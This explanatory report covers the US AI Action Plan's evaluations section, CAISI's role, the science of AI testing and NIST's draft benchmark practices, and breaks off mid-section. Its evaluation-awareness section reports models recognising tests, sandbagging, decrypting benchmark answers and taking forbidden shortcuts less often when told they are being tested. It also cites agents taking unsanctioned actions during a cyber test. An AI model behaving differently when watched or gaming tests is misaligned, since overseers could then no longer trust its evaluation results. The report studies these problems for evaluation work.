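# Building a federal AI evaluations ecosystem under the 2025 US AI Action Plan

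## What the Action Plan asked for and who was to do it

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It lists what the Trump administration wants federal agencies to do about artificial intelligence (AI) under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The innovation part includes a short section on testing AI systems, titled "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", which gives its reasons in three sentences and recommends five actions.

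In an executive order of 23 January 2025, President Trump gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write a plan for sustaining American "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting and is responsible for overseeing the plan's implementation, according to *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a congressional hearing. The public submitted more than 10,000 comments while the plan was being developed.

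### What an AI evaluation is

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, or what harm it could cause. For example, a benefits office might want an AI model to sort incoming letters into claims, complaints and requests for information. Before buying, the office gives the model 200 old letters that experienced clerks have already sorted, without the clerks' answers, and counts the matches. The model agrees with the clerks on 184 letters, a score of 92 percent. The office can weigh that score against the price or compare it with a rival model's score on the same letters. But someone still has to read the 16 misses to find out whether they were harmless mix-ups or urgent claims sorted as complaints.

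Those 200 letters are a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If software does the scoring, it is an automated benchmark. In an agent task, the AI system gets tools and a job with several steps, such as opening the claimant's file, noticing that a form is missing and writing to ask for it, and the tester checks whether the job got done. In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people try to make the system fail, for instance by sending a letter with a hidden instruction to approve the claim.

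A human uplift study measures people as well as the model. Some clerks work with the system and others without it, and the difference in their speed or accuracy is the uplift. Researchers use the same design for dangerous skills, where a large uplift is a cause for concern. Monitoring after release checks the system in daily use. Staff at the benefits office might check a sample of real letters every month, because both the mail and the vendor's models change.

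Two of these kinds appear elsewhere in the plan under other names. The White House proposed a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for security vulnerabilities, among other things, which is largely adversarial testing. It also proposed efforts in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture to measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks", which amounts to an uplift study.

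### The reasons and the five actions

The White House's case for the section is that the AI industry already uses evaluations to judge performance and reliability, and that rigorous evaluations could help define and measure those qualities in regulated industries. The last sentence is addressed to regulators, who over time "should explore" whether evaluations can help them apply existing laws to AI systems.

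That last remark could have the largest consequences of the three, though "over time" and "explore" make it tentative. Many existing laws apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, a lender may not discriminate, whatever software it uses, and a medical device has to be safe. Such laws mostly lack an agreed way to show that a particular AI system meets them. A good evaluation could supply that evidence without a new AI statute, which suits a plan whose first section is about removing "onerous regulation".

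The plan's pages on AI adoption contain a second motive for evaluations. The White House blamed slow adoption in established sectors, especially health care, partly on distrust of the technology and on a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. In that light, the evaluations section looks at least as much like a way to speed adoption as a safety measure.

The five actions, with the bodies that the White House named for each, are these:

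1. Publish guidelines and resources that federal agencies can use to evaluate AI systems themselves, both for their own missions and for compliance with existing law. This falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce, including its AI testing center, CAISI.
2. Support the development of the science of measuring and evaluating AI models. NIST, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF, which funds much of the country's university research) and "other Federal science agencies" share the lead.
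3. Hold meetings at least twice a year at which federal agencies and researchers exchange what they have learned about building evaluations. CAISI is the host.
4. Invest in testbeds, meaning facilities or data environments in which people can try AI systems under controlled conditions. The money is to come through the Department of Energy and NSF. The plan's examples of sectors are agriculture, transportation and health care delivery.
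5. Convene the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organizations that does measurement research with NIST. The Department of Commerce leads. The aim is to find techniques and metrics that are "proven, scalable, and interoperable", so that results from one place make sense in another.

Under the first action, NIST writes methods and the agencies do the testing. That division makes sense, since a tax office and a veterans' hospital need to know different things about the same model, and NIST staff have no firsthand knowledge of either job. The White House asked for both steps, so a finished NIST guideline isn't enough until an agency uses it to run a test.

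The White House assigned the testbeds to the Department of Energy and NSF rather than to NIST, the agency most people associate with measurement, and gave no reason. The Department of Energy has the facilities for this work. It oversees the National Laboratories, and the House Science Committee notes that it operates three of the world's fastest supercomputers. Congress had separately directed NIST to establish AI testbeds in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, as NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* records. Congress wanted testbeds to support "robust and trustworthy" systems, while the White House wanted researchers to use them to prototype new systems and "translate them to the market".

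The only number in the five actions is the two meetings a year, and none of the actions specifies a deadline or an amount of funding. It is easy to check whether the meetings took place and whether NIST has published a guideline. "Support the development of the science" is harder to check because it has no natural end point and at least three agencies share the lead, so each can blame the others if little happens.

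The White House also called for evaluation in other parts of the plan and gave CAISI much of that work, on top of hosting the twice-yearly meetings and helping to write the guidelines. In the third pillar, it gave CAISI the lead in testing frontier models, the most capable ones available, for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. In the first pillar, it asked CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

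### Recommendations, not orders

All five actions are listed under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". In the introduction, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and his two co-signers wrote that the plan's objective is to "articulate policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver". None of the five contains "shall", the word American legal drafters use to mark a duty. The closest wording in the section is the "should" addressed to regulators.

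Executive orders are worded differently. Under the January 2025 order, the three advisers "shall" write an action plan within 180 days. That sentence required them to produce the document but did not require anyone to carry it out. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2026, directs that the budget director "shall" determine within 30 days whether any federal grant programs have money for developers of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. Because the order names an official, a task and a deadline, anyone can ask after 30 days whether the official has done the task.

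The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, does not list the Action Plan as a source of AI requirements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies 94 current AI requirements with government-wide reach, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. It mentions the plan only as a document with "recommended policy actions". Three of the six orders came out on the same day as the plan. They dealt with ideological neutrality in the AI models that agencies buy, exports, and permits for data centers, and no order was dedicated to the plan's evaluations section.

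The difference between a recommendation and an executive order is easy to overstate. An executive order mainly concerns the president and the president's subordinates. The January 2025 order includes the usual clauses that it depends on available funds and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. So an outsider could not have sued over the five evaluation actions even if Trump had written "shall" into every one of them. A White House recommendation also carries weight with people whose jobs depend on the White House. But the recommendations set no deadline and make no official answerable, so there is no point at which an agency is plainly late.

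That leaves OSTP's oversight and whatever pressure Congress and outside observers apply. The House Science Committee held its hearing in January 2026 with Kratsios as the only witness on the program. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the evaluations section on the day of publication, calling the science of evaluating AI capabilities "still in its infancy". He also wrote that the whole plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did with it; for the evaluations section, it has depended on the agencies.

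### NIST, CAISI and the center's three names

NIST develops measurement methods, guidance and voluntary standards. Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems. NIST does not license AI products and cannot take them off the market, so its evaluation guidelines are binding only where another body, such as a purchasing agency or a regulator, adopts them.

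CAISI is part of NIST. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the Action Plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its web page still uses "CAISI" in the title of a news item about its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

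The third name follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). The new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), so a federal document about "SI systems" is about ordinary AI systems.

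Of the two renamings, the one in 2025 came with a change of mission. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center was to become industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Its six tasks were:

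- to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified tests for national security risks;
- to assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, and the state of international competition;
- to look for security holes and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
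- to work with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluation methods;
- to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Observers disagreed about how deep the change went. Carvao (2025) called it a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The list of tasks partly supports both views. Testing for dangerous capabilities stayed, as MacKenzie's view suggests, but on balance its purpose changed. The Department of Commerce narrowed the testing to "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. A risk that nobody can yet demonstrate, such as a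 future system escaping human control, fits that wording poorly. The tasks concerning foreign rivals and the defense of American companies against foreign regulation support Carvao's view.

The 2026 renaming changed much less. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the June 2025 list nearly word for word, but replaces "AI" with "SI" and a named NIST laboratory with "NIST staff".

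The center is less secure than its workload suggests, because a cabinet secretary reshaped it once by announcement and another could do so again. In 2024, the House Science Committee passed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have written a similar center into law.

### The count after one year

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, published the fullest public tally of the plan's progress, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The audit covers the status of all 103 recommendations the center identified, as of 27 August 2026.

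| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The number of actions in the Plan depends a little on how one divides the text. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science program put it at "nearly a hundred".

The audit counted a recommendation as progress if it found a public document, funding call, program or decision that answered it. The rest went into the last row, which therefore mixes recommendations that nobody has started on with ones that agencies may be carrying out in private, a possibility the audit acknowledges. That row holds a third of the recommendations, which is a lot to leave uncertain in a plan with so much national security in it.

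"Completed", in the top row, means that the administration has finished a public administrative output, which may not bring any benefit for a long time. For example, the Wilson Center counts the federal government's new AI procurement toolbox among the clearest outputs of the plan's first pillar, but reports little evidence that agencies now buy AI any better. Most of the evidence behind the whole tally also consists of outputs, such as guidance, requests for information, solicitations, task forces and program announcements. The Wilson Center says the plan has gone furthest where an agency could meet a recommendation simply by publishing an "administrative artifact".

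A tally by recommendation also gives every item the same weight. Looking into a nationwide water permit for data centers counts as much as building a science of AI measurement, which could occupy several agencies for a decade. More than half of the items are classed as "partly implemented", which can mean anything from a first draft to a nearly finished program.

These limits matter more than usual for the five evaluation actions, because agencies can complete three of them by publishing a document or holding meetings. An auditor could properly record progress on all three once NIST had published a guideline, CAISI had held its two meetings and the Department of Commerce had convened a consortium, even if no agency had changed how it tests AI systems. Similarly, the Wilson Center found that CAISI has published reports on its model tests, but that the public record does not yet show how agencies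 use them in procurement or other decisions.

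## What makes an AI evaluation trustworthy

The White House asked at least three agencies to support the science of measuring AI but did not describe what such a science would need. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) named some marks of a science: theories that researchers can test, instruments that give consistent results, findings that hold outside the laboratory, and steady improvement of the instruments. AI evaluation fell well short of this standard. Researchers were producing benchmarks quickly and expected each one to lose most of its use within months. Several of the paper's contributors work at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, so the criticism came partly from within the industry.

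Nine needs follow from the failures that researchers and testers have reported:

1. Construct validity: the test measures the ability or risk that its makers say it measures. Without it, a high score on exam questions can pass for evidence of professional skill. Testers meet this need when they define the ability, choose tasks that represent it, and check the scores against other measures.
2. Elicitation: the testers gave the model a fair chance to show what it can do. Models fail some tasks for want of tools or computing time and pass once they have them. A score meets this need if it comes with a full account of the setup and if the setup suits the question.
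3. Control for evaluation awareness: the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Some models cheat less when they learn that they are in a test. Testers meet this need when they measure how much that knowledge changes the model's behavior.
4. Relevance to real use: the score predicts how the system will do at work. Coding models solve fewer problems when the requests resemble those of ordinary users. Testers meet this need when they compare scores with results in use and correct the test.
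5. Stated uncertainty: a two-point lead can be luck, so a score needs a margin of error.
6. Unseen test data: a model that has already met the answers can score well without the skill, so some questions have to stay secret.
7. Secure environments: during a routine cyber test, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, as the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reported, so the test environment has to contain them.
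8. Outside access and independence: developers have an interest in good results, so somebody else needs enough access to check them.
9. Shared standards: laboratories that run the same test under different rules get scores that nobody can compare, so they need common methods and common rules for reporting.

### Construct validity

Suppose the vendor of the letter-sorting model advertises that the model understands benefits law. Its score of 92 percent is good evidence of how well it sorts letters like those 200, but weak evidence for the vendor's claim, because a model could sort letters by picking up on words such as "appeal" or "enclosed" without applying any rule about who qualifies for what.

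Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity because personality can't be measured directly, as height can. "Reasoning" or "safety" in an AI model is no easier to measure directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem, and that people with different kinds of expertise should help debate what the concepts mean. In the benefits office, that would give the caseworkers a say in what counts as an urgent claim.

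The broadest evidence on how well AI benchmarks work comes from *Measuring what Matters*, a systematic review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). The review began with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dating from as early as 2018 through 2024. A keyword search for language-model benchmarks narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small AI model, reduced the set to 522, and 29 experts then reviewed those by hand and kept 445.

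For each article, an expert filled in a questionnaire about the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks, the scoring rule, and the claims the authors drew from the results. For example, GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer the problems briefly, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer.

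Weaknesses turned up at every step. About 78 percent of the articles defined the ability in question, but nearly half of those definitions were contested ("harmlessness" is a typical case). Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12 percent drew their questions entirely from data that was easy to get, and another 27 percent did so in part. Only 16 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just 53 percent presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

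Building a benchmark from easy-to-get data can change what its scores mean. AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. As Bean and colleagues point out, a benchmark that reuses AIME questions is a poor guide to how a model handles larger numbers.

These percentages are somewhat rough. A second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, and agreement between the two averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is moderate at best. The experts also relied on what authors had written, so a sound benchmark with a thin write-up would have looked weak. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review or that government testers keep in-house, though there is no obvious reason to expect those to be better.

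Researchers can also check construct validity with numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two criteria that psychologists set out in 1955. The first, convergent validity, means that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. The second, discriminant validity, means that the scores should agree less closely with scores on unrelated tests, such as tests of medical knowledge. If scores on a mathematics benchmark agree as closely with scores on a medical one as with scores on other mathematics benchmarks, the benchmark may only be measuring which models are better in general.

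The simplest mathematical version of this is a latent factor model, *x = λθ + ε*, where *x* is a model's score on one benchmark, *θ* is the hidden ability, *λ* is how strongly the score depends on that ability, and *ε* is everything else, including measurement error. With scores from many models on many benchmarks, a researcher can estimate *λ* for each benchmark and see which benchmarks measure the same ability.

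An agency with one homemade test can't do that because it has no other test to correlate it with, but it can still read the errors. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can cause a model to fail even when it has the right answer. If most of the 16 misses in the benefits office came from a misplaced comma in the output, the test was partly measuring punctuation. Their paper ends with a checklist under eight headings, from defining the ability to justifying the design, and they suggest that benchmark developers publish the completed checklist with a reason for every item they skipped. A federal guideline could adopt this almost unchanged.

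### Elicitation

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation, the work of bringing out an ability, covers the wording of the prompt, tools such as a place to run code, the number of attempts, and the amount of computing the model may use.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, a capability claim that omits these details "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". It also cites two 2024 results from independent evaluators. Apollo Research observed that models that fail a task without tools often succeed in a better setup. METR found that the setup made a much larger difference than the model version on certain agent tasks.

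In more recent work from the UK AI Security Institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) varied the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write while working on one task, measured in short words or pieces of words. Many published tests set a low budget and accept only one answer, which the paper compares to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The researchers raised the budget, let the model summarize its earlier work when it ran short of space, and allowed up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, they told the model after each answer whether it was right.

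The table gives the average gain for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line computer work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
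| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are averages with a spread nearly as wide as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, but the contrast with the other rows is still clear. The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks were already generous. HealthBench scores barely changed with a budget about 600 times as large, so extra computing does not help on every test, at least in this setup. Feedback also mattered on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not.

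This matters most for the government in hacking. The institute tested ten models on 71 cybersecurity exercises, and all ten were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. Their scores at that point are therefore minimums, and nobody knows how much higher they could go. A tester who stopped at a smaller budget would have reported less risk than a well-funded attacker could create. Newer models also reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss part of the progress between generations.

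The most generous setup is of little use to an agency that wants to buy a model, because no office tells its software after every letter whether it chose the right category. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for a run if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, which is closer to normal use, success fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models would reach a correct answer and then move away from it.

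The right amount of elicitation depends on the question. For its national security tests, CAISI has to find out what a model can do for determined users, while a purchasing office has to find out what it will do for its own staff. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers plot performance against the computing used, list every setup choice, and compare models at equal budgets. CAISI and the purchasing office could then each read the curve at the point that applies to them.

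### Evaluation awareness

Frontier models can often tell a test from real use, which makes test results misleading if the models then behave differently. In a test of conduct, a model might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it concludes that a simulated action harms nobody. In a test of ability, it might underperform on purpose (sandbagging) or use what it knows about the test to cheat. For example, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs the model recognized BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers.

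*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It showed them 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether its purpose was practical or to assess the model. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the three company families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model did best.

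The measurement was sensitive to its setup. Questions that worked well for one model could leave another near chance. The scores also depended on which model had written the real-use transcripts, which should not matter but accounted for 11 percent of the variation. All of the judging models rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike. Li and colleagues correct for both effects, but their real-use transcripts come from public sources and may not closely resemble any company's actual traffic.

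A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit, on the untested assumption that the models answered honestly. In a separate study of whether models would sabotage safety research, the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 was less likely than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to raise the possibility of a test unprompted, although both could tell tests from real use when asked. A model's written reasoning may also omit this awareness. Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model was significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test and real-use prompts in all six models it examined.

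The effect of suspecting a test on a model's behavior matters most, and the evidence on this is thinner but points mostly one way. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on experiments by Apollo Research, describes how researchers edited a model's reasoning partway through a task. The model acted covertly more often when they removed passages in which it suspected a test, and less often when they inserted such passages. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be.

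In an even simpler experiment from November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but the rate fell to 7 percent when a line was added to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one task, picked because an earlier experiment had found it the most telling, so 34 and 7 percent shouldn't be taken as general rates. But it is the right kind of experiment, and adding it to any test of conduct would take little work.

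Developers could publish more about how evaluation awareness affects model behavior. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, it looked inside the model for signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this influenced a real choice. It found these signs in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

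Other developers' models also recognize when they are being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw its highest rate of openly stated awareness in Meta's Muse Spark, which named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. The findings came from Neo Research and covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). CAISI is responsible for testing Chinese models, so it can't treat evaluation awareness as a problem only for American companies.

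If models mostly behave better when they suspect they are being tested, then a clean safety record overstates how safely they behave otherwise, by an unknown amount. Bad results are more reliable, though a model could also produce them because it took the whole scenario for make-believe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a case in which a third-party evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended, because the model too often said it suspected a test.

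More realistic tests would help, but larger models seem to be better at recognizing when they are being tested, so testers are unlikely to prevent this permanently. It is better to focus on how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. An evaluation would address this if its report stated how often the model recognized the test and how much the results changed when testers added or removed clues that it was a test.

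### Relevance to real use

Even a model that does not detect that it is being tested can perform worse in real use than in the test, because the tasks differ. By December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10 percent considered the wider context, according to a survey that Weidinger and colleagues cite. In their example of what such tests miss, a model writes code that runs correctly and passes the test, but the people who receive the code misunderstand it and use it wrongly.

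*RealSWE* (2026) tested seven coding models on the same tasks twice, once with the benchmark's original description and once with the sparse kind of request that users tend to write. All seven solved fewer tasks from the realistic requests, and six of them cost more to run. The ranking also changed, and the range among four models near the top grew from 1.7 points to 3.3. The change in ranking matters more to a purchasing office than the general drop, because if every model lost the same amount, the office could still pick the best one from the published scores. Although the requests were realistic, the study did not observe programmers using the results.

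*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compared scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that many people treat as an intelligence test, with results from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models with higher puzzle scores did not necessarily win more votes, and the puzzle scores were also poor predictors of performance on practical tasks such as picking out names from a text. Votes are an imperfect measure of usefulness too, since people can prefer a confident wrong answer.

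Benchmarks can still predict real-world performance well. *CivWorldBench* (2026) found that models' scores at forecasting events in simulated societies tracked their scores at forecasting real events. Forecasting may be a favorable case because the task is similar in both settings. The model gets information, makes a forecast and later finds out whether it was right, with no colleague or customer involved. Most office work isn't like that. Together, these results suggest that the gap between benchmark and real-world performance varies a lot by task and has to be measured for each one.

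None of the three studies observed a model being used in a workplace, which is the evidence an agency would want most. Even drug trials, which are far stricter than any AI benchmark, miss side effects that appear only in wide use. Weidinger and colleagues note that a public reporting system helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17.

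The same loop would work on a small scale in the benefits office, where staff already check a sample of real letters every month. If the model agrees with the clerks on 92 percent of the 200 test letters but only 80 percent of the sample, the test letters no longer represent the mail, and the office should replace some of them with the kinds the model gets wrong. An agency that did this routinely would meet the need better than any published benchmark can.

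### Whether to set standards now

Researchers broadly agree that the field is young, but they draw different conclusions. Bean and colleagues see a pressing need for shared standards and best practices. Weidinger and colleagues also want norms and institutions, but their history of other fields includes many measures that had to change. The car industry first blamed accidents on drivers, then focused on how well cars protect their occupants and later, in Europe, pedestrians and cyclists too. Wallach and colleagues put more weight on debating the concepts, presumably before anyone tries to measure them. When an international network of government testers met in Seoul in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced both best practice and "open questions in AI measurement" as the outcome.

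There is good evidence for caution about fixing evaluation standards. Early tests on FrontierMath used a budget of 100,000 tokens and later ones used a million, and McFadyen and colleagues found large gains at 10 million. A standard that fixed the first figure would have been badly out of date within two years. Li and colleagues found that a standard set of questions for detecting evaluation awareness would have worked for some models and failed for others.

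Having no standard also causes problems. McFadyen and colleagues had to convert published limits from tokens, conversation turns and hours into one unit before they could compare them. Reporting rules would help, such as requiring evaluators to state the budget, the number of attempts and the margin of error, and such rules are hardly premature. Pass marks are harder to justify, because a score that certifies a model as "safe" would need evidence on construct validity and real use that most benchmarks still lack. NIST's guidelines are voluntary and the agency can revise them, so an early mistake would do less harm there than in a regulation.

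Researchers also disagree about who should do the testing. Weidinger and colleagues credit central agencies with much of the progress in food and car safety, because only a central body had the resources for long experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, itself a government body, argues that the science benefits from every additional party that attempts rigorous evaluations. Cost is one reason to centralize testing. In 2022, running a large Stanford benchmark suite once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, even though two companies waived their charges. The results on elicitation support having more testers, since different teams try different setups and one may bring out what another missed.

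Researchers also differ on how much of a system's internals a tester needs to see. Weidinger and colleagues recommend studying behavior in context and consider it helpful to treat the system as a black box. That is probably enough for a letter-sorting model, but evaluation awareness makes it a weaker basis for safety tests, because a model that detects a test can change its behavior. Li and colleagues would therefore add methods that read a model's internal activity. Outside researchers can't use those methods on closed frontier models, so Li and colleagues had to ask the models instead.

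## NIST's draft practices for benchmark tests

The first of the plan's five actions asked NIST for guidelines that agencies can use to test AI systems themselves. Six months later, on 30 January 2026, CAISI released a draft that partly meets this request. NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers automated benchmarks, which are tests scored by software.

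According to NIST's accompanying announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI systems. These organizations may be developers, outside evaluators or deployers (anyone who puts a system to use, such as an agency). Adoption is voluntary. NIST also hoped that better test reports would help people who only read them, such as procurement specialists.

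NIST covered only automated benchmarks because they are common and suit organizations that are short of time, expertise or money. The draft therefore excludes uplift studies, red-teaming by people and monitoring after release. NIST conceded that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective and said that CAISI expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. Researchers at Princeton University pointed out in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft also concentrates on what models can do, though NIST notes in the introduction that many of the practices work for other properties such as robustness.

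There are nine practices in three stages:

| Stage | Practice | Error it helps prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives and benchmarks | 1.1 Define the objective | Measuring something nobody needed to know |
| | 1.2 Select benchmarks | Using a test that is too easy, already leaked or beside the point |
| Running the test | 2.1 Design the protocol | Mistaking a difference in setup for a difference between models |
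| | 2.2 Write the code | Losing track of which version of the test produced a score |
| | 2.3 Run the test and track results | Getting a result that nobody can repeat |
| | 2.4 Debug | Counting software faults as failures, or cheating as success |
| Analysis and reporting | 3.1 Analyze the statistics | Mistaking luck for ability |
| | 3.2 Share details and data | Hiding mistakes that outsiders could have found |
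| | 3.3 Report qualified claims | Claiming more than the test showed |

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the first two stages in detail. Government testers from nine countries and the European Union based this guide on the NIST draft and wrote it for outside evaluators.

### Choosing what to measure

Suppose the managers of the benefits office want to know whether a model can "sort the mail". Practice 1.1 calls for a more specific question, because that phrase could mean routing letters without a clerk or only suggesting a category to one. The office decides to test whether the model can put each incoming letter into the right one of three categories, accurately enough that clerks need to read only a sample. It also writes down what the test will not cover, such as whether the model can determine who qualifies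 for a benefit.

The International Network advises evaluators to look for parts of an ability that need separate scores. Urgent claims are an obvious example, because misfiling one can leave someone without rent money, whereas a misfiled request for information takes a clerk a minute to deal with. The office therefore counts urgent claims separately and decides before the test how many misses it could accept. NIST classes attention to worst-case behavior as an emerging practice, not yet an established one.

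Practice 1.2 covers selecting benchmarks. The International Network suggests starting with a survey of public benchmarks and excluding any that are "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too high for the test to distinguish them. Evaluators should also read some of the questions and consider whether they could have been in the model's training data.

The benefits office probably won't find a public benchmark that resembles its mail. Its own 200 letters are a better choice because they have never been public, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on them. The office also needs a baseline, which it can get by asking a second clerk to sort the same letters without seeing the first clerk's answers. If the two clerks agree on only 94 percent of the letters, a model that scores 92 percent is doing about as well as anyone could.

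The draft applies rather loosely to the office's problem here, because the office had to create a benchmark instead of selecting one. NIST addressed custom tests in a later draft, NIST AI 200-2, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes.

### Running the test

The draft gives principles for designing a protocol, which is the full set of procedures for a test. They include comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization. Comparability means that if the office tests two models, it gives both the same letters and scores them the same way. External validity means that the office gives the model the letters as they arrive, with crooked scans and bad handwriting, because a test on clean retyped text would overstate how well the model handles real letters.

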